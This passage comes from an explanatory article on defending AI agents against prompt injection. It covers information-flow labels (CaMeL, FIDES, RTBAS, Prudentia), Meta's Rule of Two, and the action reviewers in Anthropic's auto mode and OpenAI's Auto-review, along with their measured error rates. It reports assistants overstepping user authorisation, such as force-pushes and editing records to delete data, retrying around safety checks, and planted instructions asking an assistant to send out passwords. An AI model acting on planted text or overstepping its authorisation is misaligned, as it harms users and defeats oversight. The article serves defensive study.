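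A simple policy might always allow searches but allow emails only to trusted recipients. Alice's address would count as trusted if it came from contacts that only the user can edit. The meeting notes are untrusted, and so is anything extracted from them, including Bob's address, so the interpreter would ask the user to approve an email to Bob.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which limits the parts of a computer or network that a program can reach. A sandbox that lets an assistant send email lets it send email to anyone, while CaMeL can allow one email and block another. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because some Python features, such as errors that change the order of a program's steps, make it hard to prove before the program runs that it will follow the policy.

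### Labels and how they combine

CaMeL fixes the program in advance, whereas FIDES (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*) and RTBAS (Zhong, Chen et al., 2025, *RTBAS*) track data with labels and let the assistant choose each step as it goes. Information-flow control is an established computer security method for ensuring that data reaches only the places where it is allowed to go.

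Each label has two parts. Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Confidentiality can be just public or secret, but a more useful version lists the people who may read the data. When a system combines data, it computes the join of the labels, written ⊔, which takes the more restrictive value for each part:

T ⊔ U = U

{Alice, Bob, Carol} ⊔ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

A text based on two documents can therefore go only to people who may read both. If *z* is derived from *x* and *y*, its label is:

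ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

Nobody can tell exactly which parts of a prompt influenced a model's output, so the safe default is to label the output with the join of the labels on everything in the prompt.

Before a call runs, code tests its labels against one or both of two rules. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call them "trusted action" and "permitted flow":

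- Trusted action: the decision to make the call, and every input that matters for safety, must have integrity T. For an email, developers can require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but let the message contain untrusted text.
- Permitted flow: if the call sends data *d* to a set of recipients *R*, then *R* ⊆ readers(*d*). Everyone who receives the data must already have the right to read it.

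### The labels for the report to Alice

Suppose only Alice, Carol and the user may read the quarterly report, and outsiders have contributed to its text. The text is therefore untrusted and has the label (U, {user, Alice, Carol}). The user's request is trusted and contains nothing secret, so its label is (T, everyone). Alice's address, which comes from the user's contacts, and the file's identifier, which the storage system generated, are also trusted.

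If the assistant attaches the report without reading it, only trusted data has influenced its decision to send the email. The combined integrity of the decision and the recipient is T ⊔ T = T, and Alice is a permitted reader, so the email satisfies both rules.

If the assistant reads the report first, the label of its prompt becomes:

(T, everyone) ⊔ (U, {user, Alice, Carol}) = (U, {user, Alice, Carol})

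Every later decision is now untrusted. The email to Alice fails the trusted-action rule even if the report contains nothing malicious, because the code tracks only whether someone could have planted an instruction there.

The outcome also depends on whether a developer requires both rules or accepts either:

| Proposed email | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Both required | Either accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
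| To Alice, without reading the report | Passes | Passes | Runs | Runs |
| To Alice, after reading the report | Fails | Passes | Stops | Runs |
| To the outside address in the planted line | Fails | Fails | Stops | Stops |
| To a second Alice, who may not read the report | Passes | Fails | Stops | Runs |

Requiring both rules catches the wrong Alice, but it would also stop a user from deliberately sharing the report with someone new. For tools that send data, Kolluri and colleagues accept an action that satisfies either rule, reasoning that the user intended any disclosure decided in a trusted context. This prevents the stranger's line from causing the report to be sent outside, but the line could still trigger an unwanted email to Carol, because she is allowed to read everything in that email.

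### Keeping one document from tainting everything

With the default method, a single untrusted email makes everything the assistant does afterwards untrusted. FIDES and RTBAS limit this in different ways.

FIDES adapts the dual-model pattern. It hides part of a tool result in a variable only if showing that part would make the prompt's label more restrictive, so the planning model can still read the trusted fields of an email while the body stays hidden. If the planning model needs a fact from the body, it can question a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. For a task such as "if an email asks for a meeting, put it in the calendar", it first needs only a yes or no. That answer can carry at most one bit, too little for a planted instruction, so a policy may let the planning model act on it. The quarantined model then extracts the date and the names into another hidden variable,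 which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker could still get a fake meeting into the calendar, but couldn't turn the task into a bank transfer.

RTBAS uses a screener to select the parts of the conversation that matter for the next step, and combines only their labels. It then removes from the prompt everything with a more restrictive label than the combined one. If the screener overlooks an untrusted passage, that passage is removed from the prompt, so the mistake may spoil the task but can't let untrusted text through under a trusted label. The screener can therefore be imperfect. One of the two screeners Zhong and colleagues built, a small neural network that uses a language model's attention patterns, was right in only 81% of test cases.

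When a call breaks the policy, RTBAS asks the user whether to allow it. Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS prevented every AgentDojo attack that violated their policies, and that the assistant's performance on benign tasks fell by only about 2% while under attack.

### What the rules guarantee

The trusted-action rule guarantees that a call with side effects runs only if no untrusted text influenced the parts the rule covers, apart from short answers that the policy explicitly permits. Rewording an instruction doesn't change its label, so the 800 rewrites that defeated the filters would not help an attacker get past the rule itself.

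For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a property known as explicit secrecy. Take any sequence of steps the assistant might carry out, and let *g* be its effect on the stored data. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of that data that differ only in their secrets, so that they look the same to an outsider (written =_L). The property is:

*d*₁ =_L *d*₂ ⇒ *g*(*d*₁) =_L *g*(*d*₂)

This means that if the steps stay the same, changing the secrets changes nothing an outsider can see. The assistant therefore can't copy a secret into a public place. But an outsider may still learn something from which steps the assistant takes. ZombieAgent leaked data this way, through the choice of which addresses to open. A stronger property would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues consider it impractical because it would forbid almost any public action after the assistant had read something secret.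 The trusted-action rule could still stop ZombieAgent if developers classed opening a web page as an action with side effects.

These guarantees hold only if the labels and policies are right and the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tools are trustworthy. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, one tool can send private messages and another returns sent messages labelled as public, so an assistant could send the user a secret and read it back without its label.

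Labels are hard to get right in practice. In tests by Costa and colleagues with GPT-4o, 152 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant and none succeeded once the code enforced the policies. But they had labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the suite used it, so the result confirms that the enforcement works but doesn't show whether developers would label real data correctly. They also mention that a system could relabel an untrusted document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, though this would bring back all the classifier's weaknesses.

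### What the rules do not guarantee

A planted line can still corrupt data that the policy allows to be untrusted. If the user wants a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague, one of the emails could instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The colleague would then receive the empty summary without breaking any rule. Labels do help with the planted line that gives an attacker's address as Doctor John's, a case that SARA's argument check excludes. If a stranger could have written the field that contains the address, the address is untrusted and the policy blocks the payment. It would also block a payment to a genuine address in that field, so the user would have to decide whether to allow it.

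A badly written policy can allow harmful calls or block necessary ones. Willison quotes the CaMeL team's admission that users would have to write and maintain the policies. He adds that he still finds such rules hard to think through after two decades in application security, which suggests that other people would struggle with them too.

The labels also show where data came from, not what the user meant. *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions a user has authorised. The same is true of a trusted label. If the user says "Cancel my job", the assistant's decision is labelled trusted whichever job it picks. In one test by Costa and colleagues, the user asked the assistant to change their password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The assistant saw the amounts but not the hidden descriptions, guessed that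 a large payment was suspicious, and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because the assistant had used only trusted data.

### Tasks whose steps depend on what the assistant reads

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same reply would complete it whatever the data contained. Sending the report to Alice can be data-independent, because the assistant can pass on the file and the address without reading them. Completing a to-do list is data-dependent, because the assistant has to read the list to know what to do. If the list is untrusted, the assistant must stop or ask the user.

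By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks depend on data in this way, compared with about 43% of its banking and chat tasks. An assistant running on GPT-4o completed 99% of the banking tasks with no checks and 38% when the code enforced the rules on everything in its prompt. FIDES raised this to 53%. On the chat tasks, the figures were 93%, 20% and 48%.

On the travel tasks, the drop in completed tasks had a different cause. Many of the tools could run in an untrusted context as long as they disclosed nothing confidential, so the rules didn't hurt the ordinary assistant, which completed 73% of tasks. FIDES completed only 41% with GPT-4o, which often misused the hidden variables, and 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Some of the loss therefore comes from the model's difficulty working with data it can't see. That part should shrink as models improve,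 but an untrusted to-do list would remain untrusted even with a better model.

### Counting how often the assistant must ask

Results like these gave rule-based defences a reputation for restricting assistants too much. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also designed FIDES, argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it sets a defended assistant that never consults the user against an undefended one that runs every action without approval. Many real assistants require approval for some actions. GitHub Copilot's chat in the Visual Studio Code editor, for instance, asks the user to approve every tool call that does more than read. So the researchers ask how many consequential actions an assistant can carry out securely without the user's approval.

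Let *v*(τᵢ) be the number of calls in the run for task *i* that the policy can't approve, each of which would need a confirmation. For *n* tasks, the study defines two measures:

Confirmation load = Σ *v*(τᵢ), summed over the completed tasks

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*(τᵢ) ≤ *k*) / *n*

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the assistant completes without asking anything, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes when it may ask without limit.

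Prudentia is a version of FIDES that takes the policies into account when it plans. FIDES enforces its policies without telling the planning model what they are, so the model may open a hidden variable unnecessarily and taint everything that follows. Prudentia includes the policies in the tool descriptions and has the model explain why it needs to open a variable and which calls it will make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse a document, which changes the document's label to trusted. If a trustworthy email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

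The group ran each assistant five times on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, with no attacks, and assumed that the user would approve whatever a successful run needed. These are the averages for the oldest and newest models tested:

| Model | Assistant | Completed, unlimited confirmations | Confirmation load | Completed, no confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary, asks before every consequential call | 72.2% | 59.4 | 28.0% |
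| GPT-4o | Ordinary, with labels and rules | 72.2% | 39.4 | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 56.3% | 7.8 | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 61.4% | 23.8 | 42.5% |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary, asks before every consequential call | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary, with labels and rules | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

Adding labels and rules to the ordinary assistant reduced confirmations by a third with GPT-4o and by about a fifth with GPT-5, and the assistant completed just as many tasks. With GPT-5, Prudentia completed about as many tasks without asking for any confirmations as the ordinary assistant did with unlimited confirmations, so the loss of completed tasks that these defences are known for had practically disappeared on this suite. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed more confirmations than FIDES and completed fewer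 tasks without any, so the gain depends on a model that can plan around the rules.

The confirmation load excludes failed runs, which makes an assistant that fails often look better than it should. Kolluri and colleagues observed that in most failed runs the assistant kept trying calls that broke the policy, and a real user would have had to deal with some of those requests. Endorsement also carries a risk that these runs couldn't reveal, because they included no attacks. If a user endorses a whole to-do list in which one of ten items was planted, the planted item becomes trusted along with the rest.

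WASP, the study's other benchmark, tests assistants that operate a web browser on simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit. Depending on the model, planted text diverted the ordinary assistant in 15% to 29% of the GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of the Reddit cases. It never diverted Prudentia, which needed no confirmations. Prudentia also completed more tasks than the ordinary assistant in seven of the eight combinations of model and website, and the same number in the eighth, because planted instructions did not distract it. But the only tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post. These are the easiest tasks for a defence that works by hiding text, because the assistant can do them without reading what strangers have written.

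Prudentia also costs more to run than the ordinary assistant under the same rules. With GPT-4o, an average AgentDojo task cost 4 to 6 cents, 4 to 10 times as much. The researchers had not tried to reduce the cost.

For an assistant that already asks before every consequential action, the study makes a good case that labels and rules would reduce interruptions without reducing the work done. The case is weaker for an assistant that currently acts without asking, because any call the rules can't approve becomes a new interruption or a failed task. The rules also can't replace confirmations that guard against the assistant's own mistakes, as Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge.

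### Rules about what an assistant may combine

Restricting what an assistant can do is simpler than labelling every field of every tool result. In June 2025, Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An assistant with all three can read a stranger's instruction, collect the requested data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this.

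Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an assistant that acts on its own should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An assistant that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as the user's approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than the third part of the trifecta, because it also covers actions such as deleting files, which do harm without sending anything out.

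Meta's Rule of Two is close to a very coarse version of the label calculus. If data can only be trusted or untrusted, and only public or secret, and a message may go out when it satisfies either of the two label rules, then a message is stopped only when its context is untrusted and its data is secret. The Rule of Two targets the same combination, but it applies to the whole session and counts anything the assistant could read, even if it never does. Developers can therefore apply it without labelling each piece of data, but it stops far more. For example, sending Alice the quarterly report involves a file that outsiders have contributed to, the user's private documents and an outgoing email, so the assistant has all three properties and needs supervision even if it never opens the file.

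Developers can avoid this by narrowing one of the properties. In Meta's example, an assistant that manages an inbox could process only emails from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. A travel assistant could open only web addresses returned by trusted sources. That condition is stricter than OpenAI's rule against altering an address, and it would have stopped ZombieAgent, whose addresses came from a stranger's email.

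An assistant can also change configuration during a session. It might browse the web with no access to private data, then switch permanently to internal systems with outside communication disabled. It may have read a planted instruction while browsing, but it can no longer send anything out.

Meta warns that an assistant can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example through its own mistakes or because a user approves a warning without reading it. Some useful assistants don't fit the rule, such as those that work in the background, where stopping to ask the user would be disruptive or pointless. Meta is investigating whether another model could supervise these assistants.

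## Using a second model to review each action

Anthropic and OpenAI already use a second model to supervise their coding assistants. Anthropic launched its version, auto mode, as a research preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. When a model reviews actions in place of the user, nobody has to label data or write a policy for every tool, and the model can interpret an ordinary sentence such as "clean up old branches". But it can misjudge an action, and there is no proven limit on how often it does.

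### The route of an action through auto mode

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug and deploy the result. The assistant first reads the source files. Auto mode doesn't review this step because reading and searching files are on a fixed list of operations that can't change anything. The assistant then edits a file in the project folder. Auto mode doesn't review this edit either. Anthropic reasons that such edits are routine and that developers can inspect them later through version control, the software that records changes to a project's code.

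Before the assistant reads a tool's output, such as a file's contents or a web page, a probe scans it for planted instructions. Adaptive attackers often defeat this kind of input sanitisation. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning but leaves the text in place, so the protection depends on how the assistant responds.

Next, the assistant proposes the command that deploys the code. The reviewer checks shell commands like this one, as well as web requests, calls to outside services, new sub-agents and changes to files outside the project. The reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, works in two stages. The first is a fast filter, in which the model gives a one-token answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the command, the command runs. If the filter flags it, the second stage repeats the prompt with a different final instruction,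 which tells the model to reason carefully before answering. Most actions pass the fast filter, so only a few require this reasoning.

The prompt tells the reviewing model to compare the action with a list of more than twenty block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for. The block rules cover actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or bypass other people's review. One exception is installing packages that the project already lists. The reviewing model must judge a command by what it would do, even if the command looks harmless. If the assistant writes a script and then runs it, the reviewing model must assess the script. It must also treat several linked commands as one action.

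Suppose the deployment fails a safety check, and the assistant tries again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic gives a similar case as an example of what auto mode should block, because the deployment could affect shared systems. The assistant receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the assistant and hands the decision to the user. If the assistant is running without a user, the process ends.

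### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else, including the results of the calls and whatever the assistant wrote to explain them.

It removes the assistant's explanations because they could persuade the reviewer to allow a mistake, for example by falsely claiming that "the user already approved this earlier". It removes the results because they can contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's example, the assistant reads a file containing an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and then tries to do so. The reviewer doesn't need to see the file to catch this, because nothing in the user's request calls for sending passwords to an outside address.

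Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other inputs. It did worse on a set of real cases in which an assistant had gone too far when it also received the assistant's explanations and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

With this design, the reviewer can't check where the assistant got the details it uses. If the assistant cancels a job called abc123, which the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the name came from a search or the assistant made it up. Similarly, if the assistant looks up "Alice" and then emails a particular address, the reviewer sees both actions but can't tell whether the contact list returned that address. This design also doesn't fully shield the reviewer from planted text, because the assistant writes the tool calls and may copy a stranger's words into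 them.

### Error rates at launch

Anthropic measured both kinds of error on three sets of actions. The first column below covers 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the second covers 52 real actions in which Claude overreached, and the third covers 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| Reviewer | Benign actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
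| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage runs only on actions that the fast filter has flagged, so it can lift a block but never add one. If the fast filter misses a share *m* of dangerous actions, and the second stage releases a share *r* of those it caught, the pipeline as a whole misses:

M = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

For the overreaching actions, this gives an *r* of about 11%. The second stage released about 95% of the benign actions that the filter had flagged, and Anthropic accepted the extra misses in return. Without the second stage, the filter would have blocked roughly one benign action in twelve.

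The 17% is a rough estimate, based on about nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. The set of attempted data thefts is larger, but Anthropic generated the attempts, and they may not resemble real ones.

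When the assistant can try again, a mistaken block usually means just one more attempt. But retries also give an assistant misled by an attacker more chances to get a harmful action approved. If each attempted theft has a 5.7% chance of success, at least one of twenty independent attempts would succeed 69% of the time. The real figure should be lower, because the reviewer will probably treat similar commands in similar ways. Even so, the limit on blocks matters for safety as well as convenience.

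Anthropic's assessment of the 17% depends on what the user did before. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably worse for someone who read every command carefully. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

### Consent that does not cover the action

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined resembled the force-push that followed "clean up the PR", in which the reviewer identified the danger but treated the user's words as consent. A command is within the user's authority only if the user has authorised all of its effects. In these misses, the reviewer behaved as if authorising some of them were enough. The force-push tidied the proposed code change, which the user had authorised, but it also overwrote the history on the server, which the user had not.

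Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt, but every version did more harm than good. This is hard to fix because people rarely list every effect of what they ask for, so a reviewer that demanded explicit consent for each one would block a lot of ordinary work. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) describes a test of whether a reviewer can judge what the user has authorised. Each of its 50 scenarios keeps the operation the same but appears with four different authorisations, so a reviewer that only recognises dangerous-looking operations can't do well.

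### Permitted and forbidden targets side by side

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April without Anthropic's involvement and reported a much higher miss rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many targets they covered and how much harm a mistake could do. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorised cancelling one job from a list that also contained jobs with nearly the same name, which the assistant had to leave alone. A fixed rule determined the permitted targets for each request.

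Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the requests in auto mode and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unsafe because they went beyond what the request authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, or 81%.

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that never reached the reviewer. In 51 of the 115 misses, the assistant had edited a file inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. The simulated services kept their records in such files, and when the assistant couldn't find the command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the record instead. This gap matters for teams whose project files control live systems, such as a configuration file that determines which servers run. In many other projects, removing a line from a local file wouldn't delete anything elsewhere.

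Leaving out those edits lowers the miss rate only to 70%, or 64 of 91 unsafe actions. The reviewer also blocked 32% of the safe actions it examined, so it was not simply too lenient. Most of the difference must come from the cases. Anthropic's 52 cases were accidents in everyday work that somebody had noticed, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. To distinguish them, the reviewer would often have needed the list of jobs and their owners, which is a tool result it doesn't see.

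The reviewer apparently still reacted to the form of a command. It missed 94% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 78% when it covered the widest range. Cancelling one job looks routine even if it is the wrong job, while cancelling four at once looks risky. Ji and colleagues caution that the mix of tasks explains part of this trend.

They also caution against comparing their 81% directly with the 17%. Neither figure estimates how often auto mode fails in general, because the overall rate depends on how many of a user's requests have close neighbours like these. On their test, though, auto mode made little difference. The assistant completed 29.7% of tasks safely with no permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode. A model judged whether each action was safe, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

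### Running a command to see what it does

Even a reviewer given the owner of every job could misjudge a command whose effects are defined in another file. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks the assistant to remove old build files and recompile the project. The assistant proposes "make clean && make", which follows instructions stored in the project's Makefile. Those instructions delete only the build folder in one project, but in another they also delete the source code and its history. A reviewer given only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

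The Caper system runs an assistant's command before reviewing it, in an isolated copy of the working environment with no network connection. It records which files the command changed, what it tried to contact and whether it read any passwords or keys. A reviewer model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the reviewer allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the assistant why.

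Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe twin, with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. These are the results for different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 71.6% | none |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
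| The same, with the model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the reviewer could prevent most of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless commands. Predicted effects reduced the harm further, but the reviewer was just as likely to block the safe twins. With the observed effects, it could distinguish the harmful commands from their safe twins.

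Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on the same tasks, and 62.7% of the dangerous ones ended in harm. Replacing its reviewer with Caper inside Claude Code reduced this to 6.9%. But they had replaced auto mode's usual reviewer with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a third company's model acted as the assistant. The comparison shows how much the extra evidence helps one reviewer model, and the 62.7% doesn't measure how Anthropic's product performs.

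In one task, the user asked the assistant to update a database with "make migrate". The command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it, but the reviewer blocked it after Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The assistant then made a backup and ran only the part the user needed.

This method suits commands whose effects stay on one machine. An email sent to Alice during a trial run, for example, can't be taken back. A program could also detect that it is running in a test environment and behave well until later, and an attacker could try to plant text in the report. Wu and colleagues left such attacks for later work. Planting text in the report would reopen the route that Anthropic closed by removing tool results.

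By August 2026, Anthropic had given its reviewer some facts about the environment without giving it the full results. The reviewer receives the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work. Before the assistant uploads code, the reviewer receives information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Ordinary software can collect these facts, and they give a stranger much less room to insert persuasive text than a web page or an email does.

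### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. When it needs to do more, it asks the user. Auto-review, released in April 2026, sends these requests to a separate agent instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the sandbox and its limits stay the same.

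*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

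The two systems differ mainly in what reaches the reviewer:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, and edits inside the project | Everything inside the sandbox |
| Goes to the reviewer | Shell commands, web requests, outside services, sub-agents | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| Reviewer at launch | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Benign actions blocked | 0.4% of real tool calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
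| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| After repeated blocks | Returns to the user | Stops the run |

The error rates come from different test sets, so they don't show which reviewer is better. Each company also tested its own product.

A sandbox blocks a connection to an outside server without judging the assistant's reason for it, so a persuasive planted instruction has no effect unless the reviewer grants an exception. When OpenAI uses Codex itself, it adds fixed rules that allow connections to expected addresses, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones. But a command that deletes the user's source code can run entirely inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check it. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests would not have reached it.

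In OpenAI's synthetic tests of planted instructions, Auto-review stopped 99.3% of attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure fell to 90.2% when the tests also included deleting and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. They report that people and automated attackers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. An assistant hiding its intentions could write an innocent-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

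### The evidence of August 2026

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans from 14 August. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the tests behind that decision, including a comparison with 1,053 human testers, and concludes that auto mode matched or outperformed manual approval on every measure.

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run the tests of planted instructions. The firm wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic didn't see, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with Auto-review, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

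The result is weak evidence about the reviewer, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with no permission checks. If that average covers the same three models, with 720 attempts on each, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so auto mode can't have prevented more than a couple. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack success rate fell further, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review. Part of that drop may be due to the sandbox, which full access also removes.

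Ten runs of one scenario are also much less informative than ten different scenarios. Even if no attack succeeds in 72 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar ones. More importantly, Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the models or the reviewer under test. It also didn't use the safeguards built into either company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

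Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer more directly in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks. Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the working environment, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

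Because Apollo held these attacks back, the improvement can't come from simply learning the examples. Anthropic reports that the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but these figures combine the held-back attacks with ones it had used to improve the reviewer. It also warns that the 7% doesn't apply to everyday use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

Anthropic also examined real users' sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. All came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto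 mode.

This is the only test here that concerns harm in actual use, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more minor problems in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower there even if serious harm were just as common. Randomly assigning users to a mode and grading a sample of all their sessions would address both problems.

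### From code to other work

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company says it used the test results to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the published figures cover only Claude Code.

The results may not carry over to an assistant that handles mail and calendars. In a coding project, version control keeps earlier versions of most files, and the reviewer can often see the danger in the command itself. The danger of sending an email often depends on where the address came from, and the reviewer can't see that in the design Anthropic described at launch.

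## Asking the user to confirm

A reviewer model that can't see where an address came from may approve an email to the wrong Alice. The user knows which Alice they meant and can catch the mistake when asked to confirm. The user can also permit something the original request left open, which no model has the authority to do. And because a person doesn't process the prompt as a model does, the user may reject an action even when text has misled both the assistant and its reviewer.

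These benefits depend on the user reading the prompt, understanding it and sometimes refusing.

### How often users refuse

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. They reject 39% of the plans the assistant presents for approval.

The 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. If only one command in a hundred is unwanted, a user who judges every prompt perfectly will still approve 99% of them. Users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another way to fix a bug. Still, the 39% suggests that people read plans and act on what they read. A plan comes while the user is thinking about the task and describes the work in ordinary language, whereas a permission prompt often interrupts other work to show a line of shell code.

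Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of assistants mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, and some reports involved both problems.

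### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic directly tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

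When shown a dangerous command, 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that auto mode allowed, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Requiring a tester's approval after auto mode's review would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had refused the commands auto mode allowed at the same rate as those it blocked, they would have refused about 17 of the 116 it allowed instead of six.

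The testers were working in a disposable test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so a developer working on a company's live database might read more carefully. But a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a plausible email to the wrong person. The drop from 17% to 5% may also have more than one cause. Anthropic doesn't report choosing the moment at random, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in this study.

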